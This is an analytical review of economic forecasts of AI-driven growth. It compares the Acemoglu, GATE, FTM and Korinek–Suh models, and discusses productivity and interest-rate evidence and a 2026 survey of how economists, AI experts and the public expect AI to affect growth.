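The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports an earlier estimate by Furman that data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. But that share does not show how much the economy would have grown without the boom, which the newer estimate tries to measure.

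US imports matter less when comparing the FTM and GATE with the data, because both models simulate the whole world and one country's imports are another's exports. The extra US spending is about 0.4% of world output. Even if it had displaced no other spending, it would have added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to world growth.

Construction also cannot produce explosive growth by itself. In Furman's simulation, if the extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, its effect on output levels off too, at about 0.45% by the end of 2028. Growth in the FTM and GATE comes from the work AI does once the data centres are running. Furman leaves the resulting productivity gains out of his estimate and describes the signs of them so far as "debatable and not large".

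### Productivity

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view of Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, that US productivity was taking off after its growth doubled in 2025. But The Nightly put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average of 2%. As of July 2026, the tracker from Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab showed no break in productivity growth from recent levels.

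Part of the recent productivity growth may not come from technology. When demand is strong, firms work their existing staff and equipment harder, which temporarily raises output per hour. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms used their resources, grew by only 0.07%.

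The data on total factor productivity (TFP) so far are poor evidence for an AI productivity boom, but they don't directly test GATE, which holds TFP constant and produces growth by adding digital workers. Statisticians might record much of this growth as investment in computers. Output per human hour would still have to rise sharply, so it is a better test of the model.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors older than generative AI, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. They still expect large and persistent gains eventually.

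AI's effect on prices is easier to see. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and that AI-related price rises were large enough to increase overall inflation. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, these costs are now raising the prices people pay for consumer electronics. This supports GATE's assumption that expanding compute quickly makes it more expensive, though not the particular formula GATE uses for the increase.

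### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), a draft of a paper published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether explosive growth is approaching. He defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. In his model, this happens if information capital (computers and software) can easily replace other inputs. Cheap information capital then accounts for a growing share of production, and because the economy can make more of it, growth keeps accelerating. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

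Nordhaus also considered whether consumers might accelerate growth by shifting their spending towards goods that technology makes cheaper. Data on 89 types of US consumption since 1929 showed a slight shift the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The table shows his six tests of production, with ratings from the Stanford tracker for the three it still uses.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford rating, July 2026 |
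|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive, but over 100 years away | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
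| Official statistics miss large productivity gains | Negative | Not tracked |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of all income. Capital's share in the United States had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and extending that trend puts it at 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus warned that nobody fully understood why the share was rising, and that housing or measurement errors might explain much of it.

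These tests suit Nordhaus's model better than GATE. GATE produces explosive growth even though its tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so an elasticity of substitution below 1 is not evidence against it. Capital's share of income might not give much warning either, because the Baumol effect means most labour income could still go to people doing the remaining tasks. By contrast, labour's share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, so models with similarly fast growth can imply different warning signs.

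The Stanford tracker rates two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and finds "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is above the 80th percentile of what earlier data would predict, and as strong evidence if it is above the 95th. By chance alone, two or three of the 12 should be above the 80th percentile.

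The tracker's count of six is higher, but the tracker compares recent data with each indicator's trend value for 2010. A trend that began long before modern AI and continued can therefore count as evidence. The two strong ratings are both for trends of this kind, one in capital's share of income and the other in software and research as a share of business assets. Output and productivity, which matter most for the growth forecasts, are still rated neutral.

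### The interest-rate test

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. To persuade them to lend, borrowers must offer higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this to test whether markets expect explosive growth. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + η × g

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), δ is people's impatience and g is the growth of consumption per person. As in GATE, η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With δ at 1% and η at 1, growth of 1% implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. GATE's settings would imply a rate of nearly 40% in 2027 if consumption grew as fast as output. An expected catastrophe would also raise rates, because people have little reason to save for a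 future they don't expect to see.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts covering up to 89 countries. On average, when expected growth was one percentage point higher, real interest rates were about half a point higher. At that rate, expected growth of 30% would add around 15 points to real interest rates. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in interest-rate changes, and expected growth was nowhere near explosive in any country in the data.

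The stock market boom is weaker evidence of faster future growth than a large rise in real interest rates would be. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and the most successful AI company may not be listed.

Real rates have risen, but only slightly by this standard. Haver Analytics, a data company, reports that the average neutral rate (the real rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy) in 11 advanced economies has risen from about −0.3% after the financial crisis to roughly 1.2%. In the Stanford tracker, the US ten-year real rate now counts as mild evidence, up from neutral in an earlier version. Large government deficits and borrowing to build data centres could also explain such a rise. A ten-year bond reflects only what investors expect over the next ten years.

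Low rates rule out less than they seem to. Suppose growth is 1% a year for 15 years, and investors think there is some chance that it then jumps to 30%. With the settings above, the real rate on a 30-year bond would be:

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 15.7% |

If growth did explode, people would be about 60 times richer when the bond paid out, so the payout would hardly matter to them. Investors therefore value the bond mostly for what it would be worth to them if growth stayed normal. Bond prices can show that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but so many other things move interest rates that prices can't distinguish a 10% chance from none. The FTM's median date for full cognitive automation is 2043, which implies roughly a 50% chance by then, and a chance that large should be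 easier to detect.

### Do bond markets know?

In their original post, Chow and colleagues concluded that low long-term interest rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely for 30 to 50 years or that markets are badly wrong. Most savers probably never think about AI when they decide how much to save, but the test could still work because traders who foresaw explosive growth could sell long-term bonds and push rates up. However, those traders might have to hold that bet for many years before it paid off, and few funds can afford to lose money for so long.

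The theory also has exceptions. If people care mainly about how they compare with others, growth that makes everyone richer doesn't reduce their wish to save. New goods could also keep people wanting to save, because extra money would stay valuable. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that economic growth "is not really one thing", so a single growth rate may be a poor guide to how much people want to save.

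Unequal gains are a more serious problem. If workers thought AI might make shareholders rich and workers poor, they would save more and would especially want safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

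Maresca's result shows that bond rates can be low even when people expect fast growth. This matters because companies' investment implies much higher growth expectations than bond rates do. Wachter and Wachter infer from this investment a boom that would raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. The interest-rate test is still useful against the claim that everyone will soon share in explosive growth, but it is much weaker if investors expect the gains to be risky and concentrated.

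### What the next few years could reveal

In the FTM's median results, too, growth becomes clearly unusual only about five years before AI can do all cognitive tasks. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore some evidence against full cognitive automation by about 2031, but hardly any against Davidson's median of 2043. Adoption delays, which the FTM leaves out, weaken the evidence against automation by 2031.

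The small effect in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario would be very hard to detect in the data. The median answers in their survey of US adults match a middle scenario in which GDP is 8% higher by 2030, or about two percentage points of extra growth a year. Even that would take several years to confirm, because US output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950, according to The Nightly. The extreme scenario would be obvious much sooner.

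GDP data also cannot show whether AI is weak or firms are slow to adopt it. If AI could do half of all work but firms hardly used it, growth would be much the same as if AI could do very little. Testing AI on whole tasks inside firms would distinguish these cases better than national accounts do.

A fairer test of GATE than the 2027 forecast would replace the planner's investment with the compute that companies actually build. If effective training compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, automation should take off under the default settings between the first half of 2027 and late 2029, depending on how far inference can substitute for training. The later date is more realistic for economic effects, because heavy inference makes digital workers expensive. In the year after takeoff, the share of tasks done by AI would rise from 10% to 25%, and the ceiling on output would rise by about a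 third. If compute stays on trend and world growth is still around 3% in the early 2030s, either GATE's automation thresholds are too low or firms are taking years to use what AI can do.

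## Why rival growth forecasts differ

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to 20 points or more. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 of them. The lowest is from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared in 2024. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with more optimistic inputs, and Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used a version of it. A newer estimate, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, covers 65 US industries separately. The table converts these estimates to one unit, along with others from Cunningham's collection.

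| Forecast | Published | Period | What it measures | Extra growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Ten years | US TFP | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | To 2035 | US productivity and GDP | 0.15 |
| European Central Bank study | 2025 | Ten years | Euro-area TFP | 0.3 |
| OECD | 2024 | Ten years | US TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 2024 | Ten years | TFP | 0.68 (range 0.07 to 1.24) |
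| Filippucci and colleagues | 2026 | Ten years | US TFP | Up to 0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past technologies | 2024 | Ten years | Labour productivity | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | Ten years after wide adoption | US labour productivity | 1.5 |
| *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, AGI in 20 years | 2024 | After full automation | Output | 16 |
| *GATE*, default run | 2025 | 2027 | World output | 20 |

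The last two figures are total growth minus normal growth of 2% and 3%. Cunningham lists them as 18 and 30 extra points (the second for 2035), but those are total growth rates. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years.

Forecasts of TFP look lower than forecasts of labour productivity even when they describe the same change. When technology improves, firms also buy more equipment, so output per worker eventually rises by about 1.5 times the gain in TFP. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 percentage points for TFP therefore converts to about 0.1 points for labour productivity, which is still far below the other forecasts.

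The low forecasts are not fully independent of one another, because several draw on Acemoglu's work. The European Central Bank study uses his framework, and a similar International Monetary Fund study and the Penn Wharton estimate both reuse one of his most doubtful inputs. Among the optimistic forecasts, the Bank for International Settlements assumed a boost of 1.5 points, based partly on the Goldman Sachs forecast. OECD economists have raised the top of their range for US TFP from 0.6 points in 2024 to 0.7 in 2025, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity* (2025), and now to 0.9.

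The economist Jonathan Haskel uses a different method and also reaches a modest estimate. He treats AI as an investment in software, data and other intangible assets, and projects from past trends in that investment. According to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*, this adds up to one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 points in Europe.

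### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu multiplies four numbers:

- **Exposed tasks, 20%.** This is the share of US work, by value, that language models could make much faster.
- **Tasks worth automating, 23%.** Using AI for the other exposed tasks would cost more than it saves within ten years.
- **Labour cost saving, 27%.** In one experiment, customer service staff with an AI assistant became 14% more productive in the first month. In another, the gain for professional writing was 40%. The average is 27%.
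- **Labour's share of costs, 57%.** The savings apply only to wages.

The result is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

so TFP rises by 0.71% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowers this to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and some of the later ones will be harder.

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. If bookkeeping costs 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. (For an industry that sells to other industries, the right weight is its total sales divided by GDP.)

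When bookkeeping gets cheaper, firms will also rearrange their work, but the theorem leaves out the gains from this because it assumes firms were already using the cheapest mix of inputs. Small rearrangements then save almost nothing, so the calculation doesn't require knowing how easily one task substitutes for another.

Acemoglu's forecast is low because of his inputs and the effects he leaves out, and the approximation has little effect on it. The rearrangements matter for large changes, but his change is small because the affected wages make up only 2.6% of GDP. Allowing for substitution between tasks, with an elasticity of 0.5, raises his answer only from 0.71% to 0.77%.

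### Changing the inputs

Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's labour share but replaced the other three numbers. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years | Extra points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Saving of 40% instead of 27% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 50% of exposed tasks worth automating instead of 23% | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| 60% of tasks exposed instead of 20% | 2.1% | 0.21 |
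| All three | 6.8% | 0.68 |

Together, the changes raise the forecast almost tenfold, though none looks dramatic alone. The change in the share of exposed tasks accounts for about half of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

The strongest case is for changing the 23%, which comes from a study of computer vision that estimated the share of tasks worth automating at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. If costs fall 22% a year, the study's estimate rises to about 50% after ten years, and if they halve every year, it rises to about 80%. The International Monetary Fund and Penn Wharton also used the 23%, so their forecasts have the same problem.

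The 60% figure is harder to defend because it comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires instead of its individual tasks. It also counts tasks without weighting them by their value. Two task-based studies found 18.5% and 19.9%, but both date from 2023, when AI could not yet complete a day's programming by itself, so their figures are probably too low for the next ten years.

The larger cost saving depends mainly on an experiment in which programmers became 56% more productive. Acemoglu left that experiment out because its programming task was so narrowly defined.

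Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies instead of counting tasks. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year during the electricity boom of the 1920s. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% a year from the mid-1990s to 2007, when computers and the internet spread. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Both figures come from technologies that could not do most of a person's job.

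### What the formula cannot produce

Acemoglu's formula cannot produce explosive growth with any inputs. If AI could do every task in the economy at no cost, the formula would give 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.57, a gain of 57% over ten years, or 5.7 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's paper leaves out three effects that GATE or the FTM includes. In his model, AI does not learn new tasks during the ten years, except through the forecaster's guess at the total, there are no digital workers whose number grows with investment, and AI does not speed up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes the paper for claiming to cover AI's whole effect on the economy while excluding the most important parts of it. This is a fair criticism of the paper's scope, but it does not show that those parts will matter within ten years.

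The customer service experiment shows the difference between a tool and added labour. The AI suggested replies, and a person decided what to send. The firm could answer more customers with the same staff, but it still had to hire to grow much further. If the AI handled whole conversations by itself, the firm could expand by renting more chips.

One can combine the two approaches by putting Acemoglu's share of tasks into GATE's production function, and a much larger share into Acemoglu's formula. The table's right-hand column uses the ceiling on output with GATE's default elasticity, assuming that displaced workers move to other tasks and ordinary capital stays fixed.

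| Share of human work affected in ten years | AI cuts labour costs by 27% | AI supplies unlimited free labour |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu: 20% × 23%) | 0.07 points a year | 0.8 points a year |
| 50% | 0.8 points a year | 12 points a year |

Either change alone raises the forecast about elevenfold, to a level most economists would find unremarkable, while both together raise it about 170-fold. Someone who accepts GATE's economics but uses Acemoglu's task numbers should expect less than one extra percentage point of growth. So should someone who expects AI to help with half of all work, but only as a tool.

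Lowering the elasticity to 0.3, which means tasks limit one another more, roughly halves the values in the right-hand column, to 0.4 and 6.6 points. This assumption therefore matters less here than either of the other two.

### One model with growth of 2% or 18%

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* also shows how much depends on the tasks. Their model ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. A rising threshold marks the most complex task that machines can do at any time, and an elasticity of 0.5 makes tasks complements. The economic settings are the same in all four scenarios, which differ only in how the difficulty of tasks is distributed:

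- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and some tasks are always left. Output grows about 2% a year, and wages rise almost as fast.
- **Baseline AGI.** Machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation. Growth settles at 18% a year.
- **Aggressive AGI.** Full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
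- **Bout of automation.** Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse at first and start to recover after about nine years, once the economy has built enough machines to make human labour scarce again.

The growth rates follow from short formulas. In the first scenario, growth is the yearly rate of automation divided by (1 − σ), which is 1%/0.5, or 2%. After full automation it is

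(A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 18%

Here A is how much output a dollar of machines produces in a year, δ is the share of machines that wears out, and ρ is people's discount rate (not the substitution parameter). η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value, as in GATE.

Growth in a fully automated economy is the saving rate times A, minus depreciation, so growth of 18% requires people to save and invest 56% of everything the economy produces. That is about twice GATE's estimate of 27% for the world now. If people kept saving 27%, growth would be 0.27 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 3.5% a year. At 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, it would be 10%. Full automation makes fast growth possible in this model, but the growth rate depends heavily on how much people save in response.

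A 40% annual return on investment after depreciation would give people a good reason to save more. But Benzell's objection to GATE applies here too, because a model with a single saver cannot show whether the people who own the machines would save more.

### What GATE leaves out

Potlogea and Ho list several omissions from GATE. Some, such as slow adoption, robots and market power, make its growth too fast, while others, such as general productivity growth, make it too slow.

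The effect of leaving out general productivity growth depends on how far automation has gone. If better technology outside AI raises TFP by 1% a year while people still do most of the work, firms add machines as output grows, so output per person rises by about 1%/0.65, or 1.5% a year, which is small next to GATE's 23%.

After full automation, the same 1% TFP growth produces much faster economic growth, because investment can then increase every input except natural resources. If the exponent on natural resources is 0.1, steady growth becomes 1%/0.1, or 10% a year. Each improvement in TFP makes it worthwhile to build more machines and digital workers, and some of their output can be invested in still more. If TFP stayed constant, growth in that economy would eventually stop.

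*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* gives an example of the constant case. When minerals receive 10% of income and technology does not improve, even the business-as-usual scenario ends in stagnation, with wages peaking after about ten years. In another version, machines also do research, so technology improves faster as automation advances, and with enough automation, growth accelerates without limit.

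GATE omits some factors that would slow growth and others that would speed it up, and they matter at different times. Adoption delays, which can spread a sudden gain over ten years or more, matter most at the beginning, while general productivity growth matters most after AI can do nearly everything. Potlogea and Ho point out that some critics think GATE overstates growth and others think it understates it, and they favour moderate confidence in fast growth. That seems reasonable for the century, but over the next ten years the omitted factors that slow growth matter more, so GATE's early results are probably much too high.

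The forecasts also differ in timing, so a modest forecast for ten years can be compatible with explosive growth later. Acemoglu's formula covers only one decade and does not extend to the 2040s.

### Sources of the disagreement

| Question | Low forecasts | High forecasts | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tasks will AI do, and when? | About 5% in ten years | Most or all within 20 years | Factual |
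| Is AI a tool or added labour? | A tool that lowers costs | Digital workers whose number can grow | Mostly model form |
| How does investment respond? | Little or no extra investment | A quarter of output goes to AI, or total saving doubles | Both |
| How strongly do tasks limit one another? | Makes little difference to small changes | Elasticity of 0.5 to 0.61 | Mostly factual |
| Does research speed up? | Left out | For chips and algorithms in GATE, for everything in some other models | Both |

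The number of tasks is the easiest of these to settle, because researchers can test AI on real work and repeat the test each year. The choice of whether to treat AI as labour should depend on how often AI can finish a job without a person. Acemoglu's formula better describes tasks where somebody still has to check every step. A forecast for the whole economy probably needs both approaches, with the balance between them shifting as AI improves.

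The elasticity is a property of the economy, but existing data measure it poorly, and it may change. The disagreement about research is partly about what AI can do and partly about whether the steps still done by humans will limit progress. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a review of this literature, includes the argument that a few hard-to-improve steps can limit how much AI adds to the output of ideas. This is the "weak links" argument applied to laboratories. Aghion and Bunel give the example of AI that proposes millions of new materials, each of which someone still has to test.

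Some authors think the question of how capable AI will become matters far more than the rest. Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly attributes the gap to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists do not. Korinek and Suh's results support this view, since the same economics gives growth of 2% or 18% depending on the assumptions about AI. But if this were the whole explanation, economists who assumed very capable AI would forecast very fast growth.

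### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested this for the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Everyone forecast the US growth they expected, and the growth they would expect if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid.

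In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers and customer service agents, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It does these things as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The scenario describes only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how fast firms would use it.

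| Median forecast of yearly US growth | 2025–29, expected | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, expected | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists still expect modest growth even when told to assume AI far beyond anything in Acemoglu's calculation. Their forecasts for 2045–49 are the better test of this, because firms would have had at least 15 years to adopt the AI by then. The median forecast for that period is 3.5% growth, and the median of the economists' 90th-percentile forecasts is only 7%. On average, they gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and rapid or moderate progress combined a 61% chance.

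Their most common explanation was slow adoption, which they compared to that of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought social unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could reduce growth in the rapid scenario.

The forecasts imply that AI replaces surprisingly little human work. Karger and colleagues calculate that US output in 2050 would be 25% higher in the economists' rapid scenario than in their ordinary forecast. In GATE's production function, again with mobile workers and fixed ordinary capital, unlimited AI labour would produce that gain by taking over just 13% of the work people would otherwise do. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would take 21%. (The ordinary forecast already includes some effect from AI, so the total would be somewhat higher.)

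Yet the same economists expect people to use generative AI in 62% of working hours by 2050 if progress is rapid. They seem to imagine AI mainly as something people work with, which described AI well in 2023 but fits poorly with a scenario in which AI outperforms people at most tasks. Adoption delays can explain slow growth in 2030, but it is harder to see how they could hold back so much of the gain for 20 years, unless law or custom reserves a large part of the economy for people.

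### Whether the survey settles the dispute

Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29. About 16% came from disagreement about how the economy would develop at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely each level was. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Contrary to Cunningham, they concluded that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of capable AI.

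This is good evidence about the economists in the survey, but much weaker evidence about the gap between Acemoglu and GATE. Very few respondents expected growth near 20% a year, and the analysis capped growth forecasts at 10% so that extreme ones would not dominate. The cap reduced the influence of the views that would need explaining. The scenarios are also broad. Two people who assume rapid progress may disagree about how far AI gets beyond the scenario's minimum, and the analysis would classify this as a disagreement about economics.

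Respondents may also have stayed close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region had little effect on the results, but it cannot correct for differences in opinion between those who took part and those who did not.

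Other surveys have asked narrower questions. In the largest that Karger and colleagues describe, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. That is close to the FTM's median of 2043 for full cognitive automation, so Davidson's dates are not extreme for the field. A Clark Center poll of prominent US economists found that most agreed AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

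A separate panel of experts answered similar questions in February 2026. They considered rapid AI progress more likely than the main survey's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were almost the same.
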